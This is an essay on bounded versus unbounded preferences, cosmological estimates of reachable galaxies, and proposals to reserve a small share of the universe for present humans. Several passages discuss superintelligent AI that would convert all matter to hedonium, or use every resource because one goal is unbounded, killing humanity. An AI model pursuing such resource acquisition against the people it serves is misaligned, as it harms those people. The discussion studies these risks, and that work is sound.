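# Cheap, Bounded Preferences and the Use of Cosmic Resources

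## What is at stake: eight billion lives and twenty billion galaxies

Some human preferences are bounded, meaning that past some point more resources cannot satisfy them any further. One example is the wish for a long and healthy life for each of the roughly eight billion people now alive, which would take a large but limited amount of food, medicine, energy and research. Other preferences have no such limit. Someone who wants there to be as much happiness as possible could use every star, because one more star could always support more happy lives.

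The contrast between the two becomes extreme for a civilisation that spreads through space. Such a civilisation could in principle reach billions of galaxies, and long lives for everyone now alive would take about one part in a billion of those resources, or far less. Whoever controls the resources therefore has an obvious reason to secure those lives before anything else. The choice is harder than the proportions suggest, because a tiny share of an enormous total is still a large amount, and people who want very different things from the universe need some way to compare their losses.

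### Value functions, and two views about people

At minimum, a preference is a ranking of outcomes. A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another, which anyone choosing under uncertainty also needs to know. A value function adds this information by giving each outcome a number.

The usual way to set the numbers is to compare outcomes with gambles. *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 Forethought essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, does this for the whole future of humanity. It sets extinction at 0 and the best future that humanity could feasibly achieve at 1. The value of a future between them is the probability *p* at which getting that future for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with chance *p* of the best future and extinction otherwise. For someone who finds the two equally good when *p* is 60 per cent, that future has a value of 0.6.

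The expected value of a gamble is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A coin toss between the best future and extinction has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so the same person should prefer the certain future at 0.6. This works only if, among other conditions, the ranking covers every pair of prospects and contains no cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that some reasonable moral views fail these conditions. They also distinguish whether a gamble is better from whether it is permissible, since a person can think a gamble better and still think it wrong to take it on other people's behalf. Values assigned in this way reflect an attitude to risk. Anyone who gives a modest future a value of 0.8, for example, prefers it to a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of the best future and a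 25 per cent chance of extinction.

Two moral views will come up often. Total utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare, counting everyone who will ever exist. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of the online textbook utilitarianism.net, lists this "total view" among five approaches to comparing populations. On this view, adding a happy person improves the outcome, whoever that person is. Total utilitarianism is therefore the standard example of a linear aim, meaning one for which, at large scales, twice the resources can produce twice the value.

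On a person-affecting view, by contrast, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone. So creating happy people does not in itself make an outcome better, though making existing people happier does.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) works out what total utilitarianism and person-affecting views imply about space. For a total utilitarian, every star whose light goes unused is a loss of lives that people could have lived. On a person-affecting view, even human extinction is bad only because of what it does to past and ongoing lives, and distant galaxies matter only as far as existing people can benefit from them. Bostrom left open how large that benefit could be. Extra wealth helps a person less and less once basic needs are met, and Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of much more modest means. But advanced technology might turn resources into greatly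 expanded minds and subjective lifespans of billions of years, and it is far from clear that the benefits of those would diminish in the same way. Few resources would be enough to give the present population long and healthy lives in the ordinary sense, but a person-affecting view does not by itself limit what is good for them to that.

### How much a civilisation could reach

The expansion of the universe limits how far our influence can reach. The space between distant galaxies is growing faster and faster, so light leaving Earth today will never reach anything beyond a certain distance. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years, measured to where the galaxies are now, and calls the sphere within it the "affectable universe". That sphere contains less than 5 per cent of the galaxies we can currently observe.

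Ord estimates the number of galaxies by multiplying volume by density. The sphere contains about 1.9 × 10¹³ cubes a million light years on a side, and a fairly recent estimate is that each cube holds 0.0009 galaxies on average, which makes about 17 billion galaxies. Ord gets 17.5 billion and rounds it up to 20 billion because the density is so uncertain. For stars, Ord gives only a range, from 10²¹ to 10²³. Forethought uses the same 20 billion galaxies and takes 10²² stars, the middle of that range.

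*A Map of the Universe*, by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott and colleagues, provides an independent check on the number of stars. It uses the average density of stars, rather than a count of galaxies, to estimate that radio signals from Earth will only ever pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars. This is a fifth of the Forethought figure, close enough to count as agreement in this subject.

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a study of how a civilisation could launch self-copying probes at every galaxy within reach, gives a figure of 4 billion galaxies. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a 2025 essay on humanity's prospects in a world that superintelligent AI controls, uses the same figure. The gap between 4 and 20 billion comes mostly from counting different things. Armstrong and Sandberg counted only "bright" galaxies, which gives a density a little under half of Ord's.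 They also calculated how far a probe could travel, while Ord calculated how far light could. A probe that leaves at 99 per cent of the speed of light and then coasts loses speed as space expands, and in their calculation it never gets further than about 13.3 billion light years. A sphere of that radius has roughly half the volume of Ord's. Together, the two differences account for a factor of about four and a half, which is nearly all of the gap.

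Speed makes a larger difference than either of these. At a launch speed of 80 per cent of the speed of light, Armstrong and Sandberg's count drops to 762 million galaxies, and at 50 per cent it drops to 116 million. Reach falls less sharply under Ord's rule for ships that keep a constant speed. Volume is proportional to the cube of distance, so ships with a top speed of a tenth of the speed of light could reach a thousandth of the matter reachable at light speed. These estimates assume that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, stays constant over time, as in the standard cosmological model. If the acceleration does not continue, the limits may be quite different. It is also unknown whether other civilisations will reach some of those galaxies first.

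This barely weakens the claim that the preference is cheap. Even if only 116 million galaxies were available, one galaxy would be less than one part in 100 million of the total. The round figures of 20 billion galaxies and 10²² stars are good enough for this argument.

### Three prices for the same eight billion lives

The resources needed to give everyone a long and healthy life depend on how generous the allowance is. Three sizes of allowance are convenient because each follows a boundary that exists in nature.

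The smallest is the sunlight that falls on Earth. A civilisation that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) could leave a gap so that light still reached the planet. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, a 2024 MIRI essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on whether a superintelligent AI would leave such a gap, puts Earth's share of the Sun's output at about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Earth blocks a disc of area π*R*², and at Earth's distance *d* the Sun's light spreads over a sphere of area 4π*d*², so the fraction is (*R*/2*d*)². With a radius of 6.4 million metres and a distance of 150 billion metres, that is (2.13 × 10⁻⁵)², or 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts.

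That is ample for eight billion people. A human body runs on about 100 watts, according to the same essay, so eight billion bodies need 800 billion watts, or about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. People also want houses, hospitals and travel, which take more power than their bodies do. But Ord estimates that humanity now controls about 12 trillion watts in total, and Earth receives some 14,000 times as much from the sun.

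The middle estimate of what is needed is one whole star, such as the Sun with all its planets. Out of 10²² stars, that is a share of 10⁻²². Split eight billion ways, the Sun's output would give each person nearly 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, about 4,000 times what all of humanity uses today. It is hard to think of anything a long and healthy life could require that this would not supply.

The largest allowance is the Milky Way, which has about 2.5 × 10¹¹ stars by Armstrong and Sandberg's count, or roughly thirty for each person alive. It is one galaxy in 20 billion, a share of 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Thirty stars each is more than anyone needs to be healthy, so this allowance serves as an upper limit for readers who suspect that the smaller ones leave something out.

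These shares come from counting stars and galaxies as if they were all alike, and they are not. Ord also estimates the power of the starlight at each scale, which allows a second calculation:

| What is set aside | Power of its light | Share by counting | Share by starlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight that falls on Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ watts | 4.5 × 10⁻³² | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| One star (the Sun) | 4 × 10²⁶ watts | 10⁻²² | 10⁻²⁰ |
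| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ watts | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Everything within reach | 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts | 1 | 1 |

The top figure in the third column is the Earth's fraction of one star multiplied by that star's fraction of the total: 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻²². Measured by starlight, the two smaller shares are about a hundred times larger and the Milky Way's is twenty times larger, because the Sun outshines the typical star and the Milky Way outshines the typical galaxy. Even the hundredfold increase makes little difference here, since it only raises a star's share from one part in ten thousand billion billion to one part in a hundred billion billion.

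### Cheap compared with what

All three amounts are small relative to the total, and this report will use "cheap" in that sense. MIRI's essay converts the smallest into money. A fraction of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77. Yudkowsky uses the comparison to warn against inferring that someone will give something up because they can easily spare it. Arnault could easily spare $77 for a stranger, but he won't unless he happens to want to, because a low price only makes it easier to act on a motive he already has.

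Setting aside even one star gives up a great deal in absolute terms. Bostrom supposes, conservatively, that an average star could sustain ten billion biological humans. On that figure, reserving one star for the present population of eight billion gives up room for ten billion other people at any given time. The loss is larger if the star could instead support simulated minds. Bostrom estimates that one star's resources could provide 10⁴² computer operations a second and that simulating one human brain takes 10¹⁷, which leaves room for 10²⁵ minds. Setting aside the Milky Way would multiply either loss by a few hundred billion.

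A total utilitarian can correctly describe the same sacrifice as 10⁻²² of everything achievable or as ten billion people who never get to live. An objection to the sacrifice looks petty under the first description and grave under the second, and much of the disagreement about cheap preferences comes from people who have only one of them in mind. For comparison, Ord calculates that cosmic expansion, which is nobody's fault, puts about three galaxies a year permanently out of reach, so a reserve the size of the Milky Way sets back a linear aim about as much as a four-month delay in setting out.

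The preference is not cheap today either. Millions of children die every year from easily preventable diseases, as Forethought notes, and no medicine yet stops ageing at any price. If decent health care cost $5,000 per person each year, the annual bill for eight billion people would be $40 trillion, a tenth of Forethought's $400 trillion estimate of the world's wealth. Even the smallest of the three amounts, the sunlight that falls on Earth, is less than one part in a billion of a civilisation's energy only once it can collect about half of the Sun's output, and most people now alive may well be dead by then. Bostrom still thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs within their lifetimes at less than 1 per cent.

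## What makes a preference bounded, and what makes it cheap

A bounded preference can be fully satisfied, but doing so is not always cheap. Someone who wanted a Dyson sphere around each of 10²¹ stars would have a bounded preference, but satisfying it would use a tenth of all the stars within reach.

### Two curves

Let *x* be the resources that go to a preference and *c* some fixed amount, such as one star. The simplest bounded value function is min(*x*/*c*, 1), the smaller of *x*/*c* and 1. It rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to *c*, then stays flat, so its saturation point is *c*. We can call it the step function, although it rises gradually rather than jumping. Its holder is just like someone with a linear aim until *x* reaches *c*, and has no use for more resources after that.

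The smooth function *x*/(*x* + *c*) also has a ceiling of 1, but never reaches it. Its value is 0.5 at *c*, 0.9 at 9*c* and 0.99 at 99*c*. Coming within a fraction *ε* of the ceiling takes *c*(1 − *ε*)/*ε*, so the saturation point depends on the tolerance chosen. If *c* is one star, coming within one part in a million takes about a million stars, which is only 10⁻¹⁶ of the total. The preference is therefore cheap at any tolerance a person is likely to choose.

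If *c* is raised to 10²² stars, everything within reach has a value of only 0.5. The first tenth of it has a value of 0.091, compared with 0.1 on a straight line with the same starting slope. This preference is bounded in theory, but it is close to linear for a civilisation confined to its reachable resources.

These values also describe attitudes to gambles. Suppose someone has 99 stars and could risk them all for a chance at 10²² stars. With the smooth function and a *c* of one star, they would take the gamble only if the chance were better than 99 per cent. With a linear aim, they would take it at a chance of one in 10²⁰.

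*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives a definition that also works for goods other than stars. Value has an upper bound if there is some payoff *x* and some number *n* such that no finite payoff is more than *n* times as good as *x*. The smooth function meets this definition with *x* = *c* and *n* = 2, because nothing is more than twice as good as having *c*. Political philosophers call a similar idea "satiability". Joseph Raz claimed in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that the ideals at the foundation of morality and politics are all satiable, meaning that people can fulfil them completely. Edward (2022) argues that this claim is inconsistent with Raz's own approach to saving lives.

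### Small changes to the example

A preference for each of eight billion people to live eighty healthy years is fully satisfied at 640 billion healthy years of life. It has the shape of the step function, at least for someone who thinks sparing twice as many people an early death is twice as good.

Without the limit of eighty years, the preference is bounded only if extra years of life eventually add less and less value, up to some limit. Beckstead and Thomas cite the philosopher Bernard Williams for the classic statement of the view that they do, but are themselves sceptical of it. If a person's ten-thousandth year matters as much as their thirtieth, the preference is linear in years lived, even though it concerns only eight billion people. Its early stages are still very cheap. If a civilisation could store all the energy that the Sun will give off in the next five billion years, and use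 it at 100 watts per human body, it could sustain eight billion bodies for about 2 × 10²⁴ years. The supply would still run out eventually, and each further star would make it last longer.

"Healthy descendants for ever" doesn't specify how many descendants. If the population stays at eight billion, the preference is much like the one for endless life. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year, it reaches 10³² in about 5,100 years. That is as many people as could live around all the reachable stars, using Bostrom's figure of ten billion per star. Ships could not spread nearly that fast, so the descendants would be short of room from early on and would have a use for every star they reached.

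The preference to be better off than everyone else has a clear maximum, since nobody can do better than first place. But its saturation point, the amount of resources needed to reach that maximum, can range from slightly more than a village to slightly more than a galaxy, depending on what the next richest person owns. Two people who both want first place cannot both have it, however many resources the universe contains. One of them could also get it without gaining any resources, by ruining the other. A preference is cheap in a useful sense only if its saturation point doesn't depend on what other people have.

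The wish that there be no suffering anywhere is also bounded, and someone who holds it needs no stars of their own. But fulfilling it limits what other people may do with their stars. And if animals are already suffering on some distant planet, fulfilling it requires going there.

### A diver's oxygen

Most people have many preferences, some bounded and some not. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this combination in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. A diver whose gear fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air don't keep stockpiling oxygen. The wish to make the world better has no such limit for someone who keeps seeing easy ways to do it, so that person's preferences as a whole are insatiable.

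Suppose someone's total value is min(*x*/*c*, 1) + *ky*, where *x* is the resources that go to a bounded aim, *c* is the amount that fully satisfies it, *y* is the resources that go to a linear aim, and *k* is any positive number. Each unit of *y* adds *k* even after *x* reaches *c*, so the total has no ceiling, however small *k* is and however many other bounded terms we add.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the hope that an AI with mostly modest goals would take what it needed and leave the rest to humanity. If even one of its goals could never be fully satisfied, the AI would have a use for everything else. A goal that can be satisfied might still require a whole galaxy. Even with a modest goal, the AI could keep using resources to become more certain of success, without wanting more of the thing itself.

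A person's bounded preferences can still be met when their other preferences are unbounded. Someone with boundless ambitions still has enough air to breathe, for example. But having one cheap preference doesn't mean a person will be content with a small share of resources. That follows only if all their preferences are cheap.

### When the bound covers the whole universe

Moral views can also be bounded, and a choice that Forethought describes gives one reason to want a bounded view. One option is a guaranteed "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live in the solar system, free and wonderfully happy, with almost no human or animal suffering. The other is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. On a linear view, the gamble is better by a factor of about 10¹⁷, because the utopia uses only one star. A bounded view can avoid that conclusion,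 but how it does so depends on what the bound applies to.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most natural choice is to bound the value of the universe as a whole. On leading cosmological theories, the part we can observe is a tiny fraction of what exists, so there are very likely a vast number of other civilisations. Humanity can then change the total only slightly, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough range, so in practice this aim is linear. Suppose the rest of the universe holds a thousand times as much good as humanity could ever produce, and total value follows the smooth function with *c* equal to one star. Half of humanity's reachable resources then brings 50.02 per cent of the gain that all of them would bring, and a single star brings about 10⁻²² of it.

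Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove a precise version of the point for several views, including average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare. Suppose ten billion people have a welfare of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or add a hundred billion new people at 1.5. The averages would be 2 and about 1.45, so it is better to raise the existing people. But if there are also a trillion people whom the choice doesn't affect, with an average welfare of zero, the averages become about 0.02 and 0.14, and adding people is better. By their formula, about 4.3 billion such people are enough to reverse the ranking.

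Tarsney and Thomas show that with a large enough background population, average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by a simple sum, in which each new life counts for its welfare minus the background average. The same is true of "variable value" views, on which each extra life adds less value and the total is bounded. Such a sum needn't favour more people. If a background population of a trillion had an average welfare of 2, each new life at 1.5 would make things worse.

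How large the background population must be for value to be nearly linear depends on the choice. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population, which includes past animals, is at the very least much larger than the present human population. That matters for planet-scale choices. For value to be nearly linear across 10²² stars, the background population must be much larger than any population those stars could support, and only other civilisations could make it that large.

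The conclusion depends on other civilisations existing, and "very likely" may not be enough. Suppose *c* is still one star and there is a 1 per cent chance that the rest of the universe is empty. If it is empty, humanity's first star raises the value of the universe from 0 to 0.5. If it is crowded, as in the example above, everything humanity could ever do adds about 10⁻²⁸. Anyone who maximises expected value will therefore plan almost entirely for the empty universe, where one star provides half the possible value, and the view is cheap again. MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim is safe only if the chance of being alone is far below 10⁻²⁸, or if *c* is so enormous that the curve is straight over humanity's whole range whether or not other civilisations exist.

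Beckstead and Thomas point out another awkward consequence of a bound on the value of the whole universe. If remote galaxies had gone well enough long ago, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty today would have only trivial value.

The wish for eight billion people to have long and healthy lives avoids all of these difficulties. It is about particular people, so the happiness of aliens doesn't count towards it. Beckstead and Thomas allow that some goods may, by their nature, be impossible to realize in distant times and places, and the survival of one's neighbours is surely one of them.

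### Counting goods and bads

The alternative is to bound only the difference humanity makes to the universe. The bound has to be low, or the view is again linear in practice. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that someone drawn to such a view will think common-sense utopia already gets at least halfway to the bound.

The next choice is how to combine goods, such as flourishing lives, with bads, such as lives of suffering. Forethought describes two methods. Separate counting applies the bounded function to the total goods and to the total bads, then combines the two results. Joint counting subtracts the bads from the goods first and applies the function once. Forethought's example compares a mixed outcome, with 10 units of good and 1 of bad, to a pure outcome, with 5 units of good and no bad. With the smooth function and *c* = 1, the mixed outcome scores 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 under separate counting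 and 9/10 = 0.9 under joint counting. The pure outcome scores 5/6 = 0.83 under both, so it is better than the mixed outcome under separate counting but worse under joint counting.

The disagreement becomes extreme at the scale of the cosmos. In the table below, the unit is what one star can produce, and common-sense utopia is worth exactly 0.5. The middle column drops the bound on bads, so each star of bads subtracts a full unit.

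| Future | Separate, bads bounded | Separate, bads unbounded | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star, all good | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10²² stars, all good | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10²² stars, one of them bad | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 10²² stars, ten of them bad | 0.09 | −9 | 1 |

The third row contains MacAskill and Moorhouse's result. If one star of goods gets halfway to the ceiling, and the view treats goods and bads alike, then one star of bads gets halfway to the floor. A civilisation that fills the universe and uses one part in 10²² of it badly, and the rest well, loses half of the achievable value. The same fraction of the world's present wealth is about four millionths of a cent. If bads have no bound, the same misuse cancels everything good in the universe, and the future is no better than extinction.

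If the badness levelled off more slowly, so that a single bad star took away almost no value, this would be avoided, but a solar system with as much misery as happiness would then be worth nearly as much as one with no misery. A higher ceiling for goods doesn't help either, because it brings back the linear view.

Someone who counts goods and bads separately can therefore get most of the good they hope for from one star, and nearly all of it from a few dozen. But they also care how everyone else uses every other star, and would give up a great deal to make sure none is used badly. Offering them a galaxy of their own would not address that concern. Someone who wants only that the present population lives long and well has no such stake in other stars, unless they also count suffering this way.

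### Three objections to joint counting

Joint counting with a low bound on humanity's contribution is the only bounded view in this scheme that is easy to satisfy. Forethought considers it implausible for three main reasons.

A view about the difference humanity makes can prefer a gamble that is worse for the world. Suppose a distant civilisation gets 4 units of good if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Option A adds 4 units either way, for totals of 8 and 4. Option B adds nothing on heads and 9 on tails, for totals of 4 and 9. Both offer an even chance of 4, and otherwise B gives 9 where A gives 8, so B "stochastically dominates" A and is better for anyone who cares how the universe turns out. But if we apply the smooth function to the difference made, A has an expected score of 0.8 and B only 0.45, so the view prefers A.

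This is a defect in a theory of what makes the world better, though perhaps not a fatal one. *Better difference-making views* proposes, among other repairs, sorting each option's possible results before comparing them. From worst to best, doing nothing gives 0 and 4, A gives 4 and 8, and B gives 4 and 9. The differences made are now 4 and 4 for A, and 4 and 5 for B, so B is better. But under most of these repairs, how two options compare can depend on whether a third is available. The objection doesn't apply to the wish for eight billion long lives, because that wish is equally satisfied whoever brings them about.

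MacAskill and Moorhouse call another problem "scale tipping". Suppose millions of galaxies of goods exactly balance a million galaxies of bads, so that the total is zero. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star then takes the future from being as good as extinction to being at least half as good as the best achievable. This seems strange, mostly because goods are allowed to cancel bads on such a scale. Few people would object to the same jump from 0 to 0.5 if the star had appeared in an empty universe. But linear views also let goods cancel bads on this scale. When outcomes are certain, joint counting with the smooth function ranks them exactly as a linear view does, because both rank them by goods minus bads. A total utilitarian also thinks that the million galaxies of misery cancel out and that the extra star makes the total positive.

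The objection about extinction is harder to answer. If goods have a ceiling of 1 and bads have no floor, a universe full of misery scores −10²². A chance of just over 1 in 10²² of that outcome is then enough to make extinction better than an otherwise certain utopia. MacAskill and Moorhouse note an exception, in which aliens would settle our part of the universe if we didn't, and do worse. A floor on bads would solve the problem, but further suffering would then make almost no difference to the score of a universe near the floor. In such a universe, the view could favor an even gamble between a vast amount of further suffering and just enough good to make up for the bad already there. Beckstead and Thomas also doubt that there is a floor, because additional years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad. Someone who wants to keep the view might accept the floor anyway, since the gamble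 comes up only in universes that are already terrible, but this is still a serious drawback to accept in order to have preferences that are easy to satisfy.

### A real limit, or a failure to notice numbers?

People respond weakly to large numbers, so bounded preferences may just be a mistake. The essay *Scope Insensitivity* collects survey evidence of this tendency. In the best-known experiment, researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Residents of four western US states said they would pay only 28 per cent more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in those states than to protect one.

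The pattern holds when human lives are at stake. When the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water rose about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths per 1,000 people a year, the amount people would pay rose fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. Another study found far more support for a health programme that would save 4,500 Rwandan refugees in a camp of 11,000 than for one that would save the same number in a camp of 250,000.

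One explanation is that people picture a single bird soaked in oil and pay according to how the picture makes them feel. Another is that they are buying the satisfaction of having done their part, which costs the same however many birds there are. A commenter on the essay defends the respondents by pointing out that someone who would pay $100 to save 10 swans can't pay $1 million to save 100,000, because they don't have it. The commenter adds that respondents may be working out a fair share, such as the $50 that would be enough if a tenth of the population gave it. Both points are reasonable, and they make the dollar figures a poor measure of what people value. They don't explain the refugee result as easily, since the number of lives saved was the same in both camps.

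This evidence seems to count only weakly against bounded preferences, because most of it doesn't show a bound. According to *Scope Insensitivity*, payments usually rise by a fixed amount each time the number at stake is multiplied by a given factor. That is a logarithmic curve, which keeps getting flatter but has no ceiling. The bird survey results do look like they have a ceiling, but it is below 2,000 birds, and hardly anyone would defend a ceiling that low on reflection.

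Someone who wants everyone alive to have a long and healthy life, and holds this preference with the step function, thinks that saving eight billion people is a thousand times as good as saving eight million. This preference is sensitive to numbers in a way that the bird respondents were not. It stops at eight billion because that is how many people are alive. A simple test for any bounded preference is whether it responds to numbers below its saturation point.

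Bounded views about the value of the whole future are more suspect because they level off at about the size of a pleasant solar system, which is also about as much as anyone can imagine. Forethought suggests that people may not be sensitive enough to scale when they picture how good the future could be. *The psychology of population ethics* describes two responses to conflicting intuitions about populations. We can identify the intuitions that come from unreliable thinking and discount them, or we can accept the conflict and remain uncertain which theory is right.

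An agent can care about scale without wanting to maximise anything. Richard Ngo (2021), in *Scope-sensitive ethics*, defends a general tendency to favour actions that do more good, and to favour them much more strongly when they do much more. A commenter on the essay suggests that a bounded function that always rises is scope-sensitive in a sense. Such a function fits the first half of Ngo's description, since more is always better, but not the second half beyond the saturation point, where going from 99 stars to 10²² adds one hundredth of the total value.

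Another argument for bounds does not depend on psychology. In Beckstead and Thomas, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each swap looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of surviving the night.

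Someone who maximises expected value can stop taking these particular swaps at some point if the value of extra years rises slowly enough. If it rises with the logarithm of the years, for example, they would stop after about 1,000 swaps. But the devil could then offer larger multiples, and only a bound on the value of extra years guarantees a stopping point whatever the multiple. Someone with such a bound must at some stage refuse a life any number of times as long to avoid a 0.1 per cent loss in probability. Many people would rather do that than take all 50,000 swaps, and they can make that choice while understanding the numbers. But the argument supports a bound at a million years, or at 10⁴⁰, just as well as a bound at eighty, so it gives no reason to expect the bound to be cheap.

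## The argument for setting a small share aside

Several writers have proposed dividing the reachable universe between a human preference that takes few resources to satisfy and an aim that could use the whole universe. They would reserve very different amounts, for somewhat different purposes, but their reasoning is much the same.

### Three proposals

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines people telling an extremely capable AI to do whatever is morally right. If the right action is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, the AI might convert everything within reach into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains, even simulated ones, are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so we would probably all die. Bostrom would rather set aside a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where humans and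 animals could flourish for billions of years and perhaps develop into something greater. Everything else, which Bostrom estimates at a hundred billion galaxies, five times Ord's figure, would become hedonium.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider "super-beneficiaries", conscious software that gets far more welfare than a human does from the same resources. Such minds might need less energy, think thousands of times faster, or feel pleasures more intense than any human can. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten such minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life. The paper compares three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving humans 0.01 per cent and super-beneficiaries the rest. For a total utilitarian, the split is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving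 super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human point of view, it may be more than 90 per cent as desirable as giving humans everything, because advanced technology would make humans astronomically rich even with the small share.

Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, imagine a genie that can do anything physics allows but cannot do its own moral reasoning. If people asked it to maximise some good, it might well replace them with something better. Baum and Owe ask whether people should accept this if the new beings were superior in every morally relevant respect and everyone alive would die. They find the question hard, and propose avoiding it by keeping Earth and its surroundings for the life already here and optimising the rest of the cosmos. They leave open what to optimise for, what to do on Earth's side of the boundary, and where to draw that boundary, which could enclose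 just the Solar System or the whole Milky Way. They judge the case for this division strong but not definitive. Baum's *Publications* page lists a 2026 version published in *Futures* under Baum's name alone.

Shulman and Bostrom's split reserves 0.01 per cent of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. That is two million galaxies, or two million times as much as Bostrom's preserve. The proposals also protect different things. Giving eight billion people long and healthy lives would not require keeping elephants. Baum and Owe would keep the elephants but permanently confine Earth's life to its own neighbourhood.

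### The argument in four premises

None of these works sets the argument out formally, but all three rely on something like this:

1. A small reserved share satisfies the bounded preference completely, or nearly so.
2. Setting that share aside costs the linear aim only the same small fraction of what it could achieve.
3. Both aims matter, or either might.
4. A large gain by one standard outweighs a tiny fractional loss by the other.

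Therefore, whoever controls the resources should set the share aside.

The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that the bounded preference would otherwise go unmet. Reserving a share would be unnecessary if a civilisation devoted to happiness would look after the present population anyway. In Bostrom's scenario it would not, because keeping humans alive is an inefficient use of matter.

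### Would people be satisfied with so little?

Two million galaxies would be far more than enough to give everyone now alive a long and healthy life. They contain about 10¹⁸ stars, or 125 million for each person.

Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 90 per cent is a broader claim, because it compares the split with a future in which humans get everything. Consider, for example, the smooth value function *x*/(*x* + *c*), where *c* is the amount that provides half the maximum value. If *c* is below about 220,000 galaxies, as it would be for all but a few people, two million galaxies provide at least 90 per cent of the value of all 20 billion.

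The claim nearly holds even for some preferences without a ceiling. One such preference values every tenfold increase in power equally. Humanity now controls 12 trillion watts, and all the starlight within reach, 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, is 33.5 tenfold increases above that. The reserved 0.01 per cent is 29.5 increases above it, so it would provide 88 per cent of the possible gain in value. The figure would be higher if the scale started at extinction, which is presumably worse than the present.

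The premise is false for people whose wants for humanity itself grow linearly with resources, such as those who want as many human descendants as possible. It could also become false if people's wants change. *Stratified Utopia*, a 2025 essay that defends a similar division, contrasts "mundane" values, which saturate at a human scale, with "exotic" ones, which never do. Its author reports that the part of them that enjoys weekend parties doesn't care whether the universe is ten times larger. But the author concedes that this intuition may not predict how people would react to a concrete offer of galaxies, and that long contact with superintelligent machines might make mundane values more expansive.

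The essay also raises the possibility that alien civilisations will leave humanity only 100,000 galaxies, which might be too few even for mundane values. But 0.01 per cent of that would still be ten galaxies, which is enough for long and healthy lives.

It matters which resources people get, as well as how many. Jerusalem, Mecca and the Ganges are all on Earth, and no distant galaxy can replace them for the people who hold them sacred. A total utilitarian, however, has little reason to prefer one galaxy to another. A small share therefore satisfies people most if it consists of Earth and the resources nearest to it.

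### What the linear aim gives up

For a total utilitarian, the fraction of value lost is slightly smaller than the share of resources reserved, because the people living in the reserved region have welfare too. This assumes the region is no more useful than any other, which may be wrong, since every ship has to set out from it. Cosmic expansion puts about three galaxies a year out of reach, so if the preserve's rules delayed the first launches by a year, the loss would be about three galaxies in addition to the one set aside.

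The loss could be much larger for someone who cares about more than the total. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 24* (2015), an online reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book, one commenter pointed out that some moral systems can't coexist even in different galaxies. If one group's ideal society involves noble struggle that causes more suffering than happiness, people who mainly want to reduce suffering will object to it wherever it is. A commenter on *Stratified Utopia* raises the same problem about wild nature, which some people value for itself and others see as full of suffering. The essay's author replies that people who want to end wild suffering usually care about the whole universe, so distant galaxies matter far more to them than Earth does.

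That is a fair answer if their concern grows in proportion to the amount of suffering. It doesn't help someone who counts goods and bads separately with a low bound on each, because a single bad star can then cancel half the value of the universe for them. As a partial remedy, Shulman and Bostrom would add measures against the mass production of misery to the compromise, even if these left humans somewhat worse off. Their reason is that humans can thrive without anyone leading a terrible life.

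Baum and Owe raise a mathematical problem for any claim about fractions. If the future contains infinite value, adding or removing a finite amount makes no difference to the total, because ∞ + *x* = ∞. They leave the problem open. The problem also removes the reason for thinking that a universe with Earth optimised is better than one with Earth spared, so it does not support optimising everything.

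### Reasons to care about both

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a scenario in which morality is assumed to require as much pleasure as possible. The preserve is for our own benefit, so only one of the two aims is moral. Bostrom grants that anyone who chooses the preserve does not put acting permissibly above everything else, but he thinks they can still give morality great weight.

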